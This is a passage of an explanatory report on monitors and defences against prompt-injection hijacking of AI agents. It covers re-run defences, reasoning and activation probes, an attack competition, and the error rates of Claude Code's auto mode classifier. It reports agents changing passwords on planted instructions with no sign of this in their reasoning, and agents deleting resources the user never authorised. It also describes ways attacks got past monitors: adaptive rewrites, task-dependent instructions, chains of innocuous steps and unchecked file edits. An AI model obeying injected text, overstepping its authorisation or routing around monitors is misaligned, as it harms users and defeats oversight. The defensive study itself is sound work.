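| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON | 54% | 35% | 0.3% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 67% | 52% | 0% | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 60% | 48% | 15.5% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MELON | 54% | 45% | 10.5% | 29 |
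| Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard | 54% | 48% | 0% | 41 |

AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended agent. With Llama, it also doubled the number of tokens the agent read, not counting the auxiliary model's tokens. MELON's weak result with Llama conflicts with its developers' test, in which attack success with the same model fell to 1.3%. The two tests used different sets of attacks, and their implementations may also have differed.

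The gap between MELON and AttriGuard was much wider when an attacker could adapt. He and colleagues let a program rewrite each planted text up to 200 times, using feedback from the defence. With Gemini as the agent, the program beat MELON in 82% of 61 cases and AttriGuard in 7%. For example, an attacker could defeat MELON by making an instruction depend on the user's task, since the agent has a different task in the masked run and would not follow the instruction there.

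All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The program had reduced the planted text to a hint that more information was available there. The agent treated the visit as a sensible way to help the user, so it still made the call when the content was weakened.

### Honest work that looks like a hijack

MELON raised a false alarm on nine of 97 attack-free tasks (9.3%) with GPT-4o. In these tasks, the user had asked the agent to act on text it would read, such as a bill to pay or a to-do list on a web page. The masked run also paid the bill, because the bill contained a request for payment. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine cases are real security risks because the user is asking the agent to follow unverified instructions. Their argument is fair for the to-do list, but paying a bill the user has named is ordinary work, and most operators would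 count the stopped payment as a false alarm.

AttriGuard should handle this case better because the user's request to pay stays in place. Its false alarms come mainly from long tasks, in which every legitimate call must pass its own test. If each call had a 98% chance of passing, an 18-call task would have a 30% chance of at least one call being wrongly blocked. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which need up to 18 calls, AttriGuard lowered the Llama agent's task completion rate by about 20 percentage points.

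The table shows how the two tests should treat delegated work. The false alarms in the MELON column occurred in the experiments, and the other entries are inferred from how the tests work.

| User's request | What the agent reads | MELON (task hidden) | AttriGuard (content weakened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the invoices | An order to forward them | Alarm, correct | Block, correct |
| Pay this bill | A genuine bill | False alarm | Allowed, correct |
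| Pay this bill | The same bill with the attacker's account number | Alarm, correct | Allowed, wrong |
| Do my to-do list | The user's own list | False alarm | Allowed, correct |
| Do my to-do list | A list with an item added by the attacker | Alarm, correct | Allowed, wrong |

MELON stops both the genuine bill and the altered one, and AttriGuard allows both. A re-run can show that the account number came from the bill, but that is true whether or not the bill was altered, so telling the two apart requires information from outside the run.

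AgentSentry, which is unrelated to Agent-Sentry, combines the two changes. It re-runs each step in all four combinations of the user's request kept or masked and the content original or cleaned. It also pools the results from several neighbouring steps to detect influence that builds up gradually. When it detects a hijack, it removes the instructions from the content and lets the agent continue. Zhang and colleagues report no successful attacks on AgentDojo with three models and false alarms on 2% to 5% of attack-free tasks.

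A related method, *CausalArmor* (2026), removes one passage at a time to measure how much each affects the agent's next action. It starts its defence only when an untrusted passage has more influence than the user's request.

### How much is settled when the agent reads the injection

These defences assume that the planted text either causes the call or doesn't. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can obey a planted sentence in one run and ignore it in the next. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They replayed AgentDojo runs to the point just after the agent read the injection, using exactly the same prompt as the original. From each point, they let the agent finish the run, usually eight times without thinking and four times with thinking, where the model writes out its reasoning before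 it acts.

If $r_s$ is the share of runs from starting point $s$ that end in a hijack, and $r$ is the share over all runs, the variance in outcomes splits into two parts:

$$r(1-r) = \text{variance of } r_s + \text{average of } r_s(1-r_s)$$

The first part is the difference between starting points, and the second is the variation among runs from the same starting point. The researchers report the first as a share of the total:

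$$V = \frac{\text{variance of } r_s}{r(1-r)}$$

Suppose half of all runs end in a hijack. If half of the starting points always lead to a hijack and the rest never do, $V$ is 1. If every starting point leads to a hijack half the time, $V$ is 0. If half of the starting points lead to a hijack 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, $V$ is 0.16 divided by 0.25, or 0.64.

$V$ limits how well any monitor can predict the outcome at that moment. All runs from one starting point have the same text and internal activity up to there, so a monitor has to give them the same score even if they later end differently. In the 90% and 10% example, even a monitor that estimated each risk exactly would be wrong on one run in ten, because the agent hasn't yet made the choices that decide the outcome.

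For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, $V$ fell from 0.91 without thinking to 0.62 with thinking across 518 starting points. The share of starting points with mixed outcomes rose from 7% to 28%. Thinking mode also uses more random sampling settings, but a control that used those settings without thinking left $V$ almost unchanged, so the settings alone don't explain the drop.

The drop was large when the injection posed as a message from the user, and small when it openly told the agent to ignore its instructions. Jia and colleagues suspect that the agent uses its reasoning to weigh two requests that both appear to come from the user, and that an obvious override requires little weighing. They did not test this explanation directly.

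With thinking turned off, $V$ was about 0.5 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Nemotron model from Nvidia, and 0.25 for the even smaller SmolLM3. Thinking lowered attack success for Qwen3-8B from 42% to 32%, but raised it for Gemini from 62% to 80% and for Nemotron from 6% to 51%. Because $V$ varies between models, an operator would have to measure it for their own agent, which takes a few hundred starting points and a handful of runs from each.

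### How the decision forms during the reasoning

The researchers then studied the starting points with mixed outcomes. They cut each run's reasoning partway through and had the agent continue from that point four times. If the continuations all end the same way, the reasoning up to the cut has settled the outcome.

On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 0.36 of the variance that remained when the agent read the injection, the first 50% for 0.55, and the first 70% for 0.62. Including what was already fixed at the start, the share of total variance accounted for rose from 0.66 to 0.78, 0.84 and 0.87 at these three points. Qwen3-14B, a larger model in the same family, settled later, with 0.30, 0.32 and 0.66 of the remaining variance accounted for at the same points. Each setting had only 32 to 39 mixed starting points, so the exact values are uncertain.

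An agent's written reasoning can show that it has noticed an injection without showing what it will do. On the banking tasks, the agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of those where it resisted. In one run, the agent searched for last month's bill, concluded that the user's message was unclear and never mentioned a password. It then changed the account password, following the injected instruction, and did the same in all four continuations of that run.

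### How close monitors come to the limit

To test monitors fairly, Jia and colleagues compared only runs from the same starting point. The score is an AUROC for telling runs that obey from runs that resist. The continuations also give an estimate of the best possible score at each cut. The results for Qwen3-8B on banking tasks were:

| What the monitor judges | After 30% of the reasoning | After 50% | After 70% |
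|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated best possible score | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Reasoning, GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Reasoning, DeepSeek-v4-flash without thinking | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning, DeepSeek-v4-flash with thinking | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning, GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Simulated next calls, GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The weaker monitors fell significantly short in all 15 comparisons across the tested settings, while the stronger ones did so in only 3 of 18. The weaker monitors could partly identify which situations were risky, but not which run would go wrong. The researchers told all of these monitors what the planted instruction was, an advantage that a deployed monitor lacks.

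The monitor in the last row lets the agent continue four times from its current reasoning, and a judge reads the tool calls that follow. The judge isn't given the planted instruction in advance, but with GPT-5 as the judge, the monitor was never significantly below the limit. In the password example, the continuations showed the agent changing the password, while every monitor that read the reasoning gave a score near zero. GPT-4o did poorly as the judge because it often failed to distinguish planted calls from requested ones.

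Looking ahead in this way takes a lot of computation, since each check needs several continuations and a judgement of each one. If the hijack would come several steps later, the calls also have to run in a safe copy of the mailbox or bank. The researchers added the stronger monitors and the simulated calls after seeing their first results, and they tested them on stored runs, so a live test is still needed.

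Some operators won't need the early warning. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored between 0.97 and 1.00 when judging the call that the agent actually made. By then it is too late to redirect the agent's reasoning, but a monitor that can hold back a call while judging it could still prevent the harm.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Other monitors look inside the model. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's activations, the numbers that represent the text as the model processes it, after the model had read the user's task and again after it had also read outside text. A simple classifier, called a probe, used the difference to detect planted instructions. It scored an AUROC above 0.99 on six models, though the tests used questions about short texts rather than agents with tools. The signal was about equally strong whether or not the model obeyed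 the planted instruction, so the probe detects that a model has read an injection and would also flag an agent that resists it.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found similar signals in eight open models that used tools. Their probes scored 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were not in the training data. The signals were often present even when the agent obeyed the injected instructions. The researchers therefore used a probe to decide when to insert a short warning into the agent's reasoning, which cut attack success on difficult tasks from 35% to zero for one model.

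High scores like these can come from shortcuts. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) scored 0.91 to 0.98 using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without looking inside the model. When they removed the injections, standard probes typically still flagged 80% of the same moments. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data lowered these figures to 17% and 11%. The probe trained on this data also raised few false alarms in applications it had not seen in training, but there it flagged only 58% of attacks in plain wording, compared with 95% for a standard probe.

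*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that probes can separate hijacked agents from normal ones before the agent commits to a call. Jia and colleagues found that probes did not reveal the decision earlier than the text does, although they had expected them to. In the first fifth of the reasoning, probes did no better than a simple classifier based on word counts. This fits their other result, because activations can't reveal a decision the agent hasn't made yet.

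### What one run per task can measure

Most benchmarks run each attack once and record whether it succeeded. Jia and colleagues found that, for agents with thinking enabled, a second run of the same case gave a different result between 6% and 35% of the time, with the highest rate for Nemotron on banking tasks. On three of the four sets of tasks, Qwen3-8B with thinking needed 3 to 11 runs per case before the majority result had a 90% chance of matching the more likely outcome.

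Average attack success is much steadier, because chance differences largely cancel out over many cases. It varied by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between full runs of a benchmark. But if two defences are each tested only once, a gap of a point or two could easily be luck. On the travel tasks, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success by 4.6 points, yet 14% of comparisons based on single runs would have shown an increase.

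The same noise affects monitors that predict, at the point where the agent reads the injection, whether it will be hijacked. In some settings, about a fifth of single runs ended in the less likely outcome for their starting point, so even a monitor that estimated every risk exactly would appear to make mistakes. A monitor that reads a finished run avoids this problem because it only has to identify what happened in that run.

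MELON and AttriGuard also depend on single re-runs. Their developers tested them with the models' randomness set as low as possible, but many deployed agents use more randomness. If the re-run differs by chance, MELON can miss an attack because it finds no matching call, while AttriGuard can block a legitimate action because the agent doesn't make the same call again. Repeating the re-run several times would reduce both errors, but each repetition would require more computation.

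## What deployed monitors and a public attack competition show

Researchers wrote almost all the attacks in the tests described so far, and most of the defences have never run outside a benchmark. In 2026, evidence closer to real use came from a competition that paid people to hijack agents and from a monitor that many programmers now rely on.

### A competition to hijack agents unnoticed

Dziemian and colleagues published the results of their competition in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

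In each scenario, an agent worked on a harmless task and the participant wrote part of the text it would read, such as a passage in an email or a code comment. A program checked whether the agent then took a specific harmful action. In most scenarios a language model also checked that the agent's final answer gave no sign of the attack. Seven scenarios had no such check, so the total includes some hijacks that the user might have noticed.

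The organisers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Email assistants routinely mark messages as read, so a monitor that checks only whether the task needs a tool would probably miss the attack.

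Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also varied by setting:

| Setting | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Agents with tools for email, finance, health care and similar work | 4.8% |
| Agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard | 3.1% |
| Coding agents | 2.5% |

A low success rate per attempt does not stop a persistent attacker. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

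Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the remaining checks in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5's answer passed in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. These shares are rough because participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, but they suggest that someone who reads only the final answer would miss many hijacks.

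These rates are for models without monitors, because the organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters. Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often hijacks happen in practice. The models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them.

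### How auto mode judges an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved nearly every request. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a monitor makes these decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans that August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026). It is probably the largest documented deployment of a monitor that judges an agent by its actions.

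In auto mode, many actions never reach the monitor. Without a check, the agent can read and search files, since this changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits later. The monitor, a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier, checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only a yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same input but reasons before it decides. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns control to the user.

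The classifier compares the action with what the user authorised and with a list of more than twenty kinds of dangerous action, such as sending internal data outside or disabling logs. The list doesn't specify the attacker's goal, which is the second goal missing in goal recognition, but it partly makes up for that by identifying actions that honest tasks rarely need. Forwarding a month of invoices to an unknown address would match an entry whatever the agent's reason.

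The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the contents of files the agent reads. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it.

Anthropic also tried other inputs. The classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic says a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own account to influence the decision. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested, as one would expect of a monitor that can recognize dangerous actions but has no record of the user's goal. Anthropic did not publish figures for these comparisons.

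Without tool results, the classifier can't check where a value such as a recipient came from, but later versions work around part of this problem. Anthropic's product documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a rule for forced deletions whose target appears only in earlier command output. The classifier blocks the deletion until the user names the path or the agent writes it out in the command. The program also gives the classifier some facts that it collects itself, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, without exposing the classifier to the full text of tool results.

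A separate filter does read the tool results. If one looks like an injection, the filter adds a warning before the agent sees the result. An attack therefore has to get past this filter and the agent's caution before the classifier judges the resulting action.

### Error rates on real and invented actions

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or a later review had flagged, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

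| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions the first stage flags. It can release a flagged action but can't catch one that the first stage let through, so it reduces false positives but increases misses.

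The 17% figure comes from nine actions out of 52, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. None of the three sets measures hijacks directly. The synthetic thefts come closest, and the classifier missed fewer of them, perhaps because sending data to an outsider clearly matches an entry on its list.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

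*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much various defences permit, also suggests that auto mode gives the user's words a lot of weight. Its testers put instructions for specific tool calls in the system prompt and recorded which calls auto mode blocked. When they put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but if the user pasted in a stranger's text, the classifier might treat the stranger's instructions as authorisation.

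Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier against more determined attacks by inserting synthetic ones into real coding trajectories. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo kept the rest secret for a second test. On the secret set, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

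### Requests that leave the limits unstated

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode from April 2026. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel old jobs for a range of tickets when some of the matching jobs belong to other people. An answer key lists the targets that the agent may touch.

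Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

When the agent couldn't find the command for removing an item, it often deleted the entry from the file that listed the items. Auto mode allowed the edit without a check because the file was in the project folder, so the agent bypassed the monitor without trying to. A monitor that judges actions has to cover every tool that can produce the harmful result.

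The classifier also did worse on narrow actions, missing 94% of the unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range. Part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats large batches as risky instead of checking whether the user authorised each target. If so, it would be weak against hijacks, which often consist of one narrow action.

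The 81% miss rate is far above Anthropic's 17% for several reasons. Someone at Anthropic had already recognised each of the 52 overeager actions as wrong, whereas AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets with similar names side by side. The 81% also includes file edits the classifier never received. Ji and colleagues say the two figures measure different workloads and do not contradict each other. A language model labelled the actions in their test, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

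Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found another reason. They ran the same tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and recorded 143 unauthorised actions. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, and only the answer key limited this to the user's own files. Ji and colleagues had described their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, so the two papers conflict on how fully the requests stated those limits.

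Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the monitors judge the same recorded actions again:

| Monitor | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

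The Claude Code figures rest on only 24 unauthorised actions, and the monitor's decisions varied. In three passes over the same actions and the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the 24.

Replacing each monitor's model with a stronger one from the same company did not solve the problem. The monitors for Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in the second stage and the program treats a refusal as a block.

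In another comparison, nine models judged the actions using the same procedure. Tool results did not help with the original requests, and the average miss rate was 58% without them and 62% with them. Once the request stated the limits, tool results reduced misses from 9% to 2%. A monitor given only a job's number needs an earlier search result to identify the owner, but the owner matters only if there is a rule about ownership. This suggests that Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results could become a greater disadvantage as users state their limits more clearly. The experiment did not measure the benefit of withholding them, because the monitors' inputs contained no hostile text.

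The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike a real user's instructions. They also changed the agents' behaviour. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

A monitor that checks actions against the user's goal needs a description of that goal precise enough to separate permitted from forbidden actions. In AmPermBench, the description was usually too vague for this, and neither a stronger model nor more of the trajectory could supply the missing rule.

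### A test with no successful injections

AmPermBench contains no attackers. Anthropic commissioned a separate test of hijacking from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, and published the results in August 2026. The company wrote 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

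The low attack success rate is mostly due to the models themselves. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. Even if auto mode had made no difference, a second round of that size would have produced zero successes about one time in seven.

The results for Codex are more informative about monitoring because its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted fewer attacks. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic review, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of that review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

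Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could also be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence, if all the attempts were independent. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. Counting each scenario only once raises the limit to about 4%.

Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to auto mode. In the competition, an attack's success on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of successful attacks on every model, those that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, while those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Testing with a fixed set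 of scenarios can show that a monitor stops known attacks and allows a fair comparison between products, but it can't show how well the monitor would resist someone who keeps trying and learns from each failure.

### Harmless steps that add up

A few weeks later, a researcher got an attack past auto mode using steps that each looked reasonable alone (Constantin, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, 2026). According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic holds that a classifier cannot be expected to catch such chains of steps. The company regards isolation from the rest of the computer and limits on network access as the real protection.

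A monitor that adds up evidence across steps, as CUSUM does, could in principle catch such an attack. Suppose the attack takes five steps, each three times as probable under the attacker's goal as under the user's. No single step would justify a block, but if the steps were independent, their combined ratio would be 243, about as strong as the evidence from forwarding the invoices. Real steps usually depend on each other, so the combined ratio would be lower.

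The classifier receives the earlier tool calls but decides on the latest one, considering several steps together only in certain cases. It treats a chain of commands in one call as a single action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does. When an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the classifier reviews all of the second agent's actions at the end, in case something it read hijacked it midway. If that review finds a problem, auto mode passes the results on with a warning, but the actions have already happened.

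To judge a longer sequence, a monitor would also need information about how the steps are connected. A list of tool calls may show that the agent opened a web page and then downloaded a program, but not that the page contained an instruction to download it. That instruction would appear in the tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive.

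## What false alarms cost

Auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. Almost every action that a monitor checks is harmless, so even a false-positive rate this low can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to illustrate the problem. The test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives outnumber true positives by about 100 to 1. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

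Axelsson then applied this to software that looks for intruders in computer logs. He assumed a small office network that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, 67% of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are correct, even when it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such software more than missed intrusions do.

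### Two worked cases

The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. If $b$ is the base rate of hijacks, $r$ the share of hijacks that the monitor catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

The table applies this to the error rates of auto mode, which classifies actions, and DriftNet, which classifies whole trajectories. The base rates are assumed because nobody has published measured ones for either.

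| | Judging actions | Judging trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed base rate of hijacks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of hijacks caught | 83% | 98.5% |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Hijacks caught per million | 83 of 100 | 985 of 1,000 |
| False alarms per million | about 4,000 | about 15,000 |
| Precision | 2% | 6% |

Both columns are probably optimistic. Auto mode's 83% was measured on overeager actions, not hijacks, and DriftNet's figures come from synthetic runs that resemble its training data.

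In the first case, catching every hijack would raise precision only from 2.0% to 2.4%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 4.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 12,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 36,000 harmless actions with no false alarms, more than three times as many as Anthropic tested.

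### How common injections are

Several research groups have searched real content for planted instructions. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, where most open-source programmers share code. They looked for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to an agent, such as HTML comments. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. In one, a bug report for Google's coding agent contained a hidden instruction for the project's own AI agent to copy out its access token.

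An average over all of GitHub understates the risk for the agents that attackers target. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were aimed at projects belonging to six large technology companies, and 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran. The count also leaves out attacks in visible text.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion web pages, or about eight per million. Site owners wrote many of these to keep AI programs away from their content. Google ran a similar search and found pranks, attempts to win better placement in AI answers and a small number of crude attempts to steal data. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

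*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. In over 90% of those, the hidden text only listed extra skills or experience for the screening software to count and contained no instructions.

All these studies count planted texts, but agents follow only some of them. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. In the web study, models followed the planted instructions at most 8% of the time. The assumed rate of one hijacked action in 10,000 may therefore be far too high for ordinary coding work. If an agent took one checked action per GitHub item and followed every attack, about one in 16,000 alarms from a monitor with auto mode's error rates would be correct.

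The GitHub study also shows the base-rate problem in practice. Two language models screened the hidden text in turn, and a program then removed text that came from the projects' own templates. Of the 1,019 remaining items that the models had labelled as attacks, 32 were real attacks, a precision of 3%.

A poor detector can also cause low precision. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing detector on 10,000 résumés, 1% of which had hidden injections, and only 0.9% of its alarms were correct. It flagged about 97% of the honest résumés, so it would have been useless at any base rate.

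### Errors over a long run

Each checked action is another chance for a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a run of $n$ checked actions is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With auto mode's rate of 0.4%, this gives:

| Checked actions in the run | Chance of at least one false block |
|---|---|
| 50 | 18% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

The errors are unlikely to be independent. If auto mode wrongly blocks the use of a company's file server once, it will probably do so again, so false blocks should cluster in fewer runs. The average is still 0.8 false blocks per run of 200 actions.

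According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, include a block. If all of those blocks were false alarms and independent of each other, the measured false-alarm rate would imply about 26 checked actions in a typical session. Some of the blocks were presumably correct, so the comparison is rough, but the 10% figure is consistent with that rate.

### When an alarm is worth raising

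An alarm can be worthwhile even if it is probably false. Suppose that, after seeing an action, the monitor puts the probability of a hijack at $p$. If it lets the action through, the expected cost is $p$ times the cost of a miss. If it blocks the action, the expected cost is $1-p$ times the cost of a false alarm. The monitor should block when the first is larger:

$$p \, C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\, C_{\text{false}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

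A monitor should raise an alarm when the odds of a hijack exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss, assuming correct decisions cause no loss.

Consider two actions by the email agent, each 250 times as probable under an attacker's goal as under the user's. If one action in 10,000 is hijacked, each of these two has about a 2.4% chance of being hijacked. Suppose a false block wastes one minute.

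The agent moves forty messages to another folder. The user could undo this in five minutes, so the monitor should block the move only if the odds that the agent has switched to someone else's goal exceed 1 to 5. They don't, so the monitor should let the move through.

Suppose the agent is about to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. Nobody could recall them, and dealing with the consequences might take 1,000 minutes. The threshold for blocking is now odds of 1 to 1,000 that the agent has switched goals, and the monitor should block the action even though the agent is probably honest.

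The same reasoning applies to a whole monitor. In the first worked case, there are about 48 false alarms for every hijack caught. If each false alarm delays the agent by one minute, the delay is worth it to stop a theft of 1,000 minutes. But if a security analyst spends half an hour on every alarm, catching one hijack takes about 24 hours of work.

Operators who ignore the base rate will act on every alarm, which is expensive, but if they ignore the alarms, the monitor is useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for ordinary intrusion detection and analyses policies based on waiting times as a compromise.

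### What happens when people review the alarms

The decision rule uses a fixed value for the harm done by a false alarm. When a person handles the alarms, the harm grows, because each false alarm makes the person less likely to take the next alarm seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He also cites old advice to burglars to attack while a building is in normal use, when the guards are accustomed to false alarms.

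A permission prompt is an extreme case of a false alarm, since it appears whether or not anything is wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the approved commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so having a person also check every command would have added very little.

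The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The study measured only how many dangerous commands each side caught, so it can't show which side interrupted more legitimate work.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published counts imply that those asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. Perhaps they did better because the day was short and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, whereas real use involves many prompts and few refusals.

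Yan also tested whether people could avoid the prompts by setting rules in advance, such as "never" for deleting things. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but it blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who reviewed each action individually. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133.

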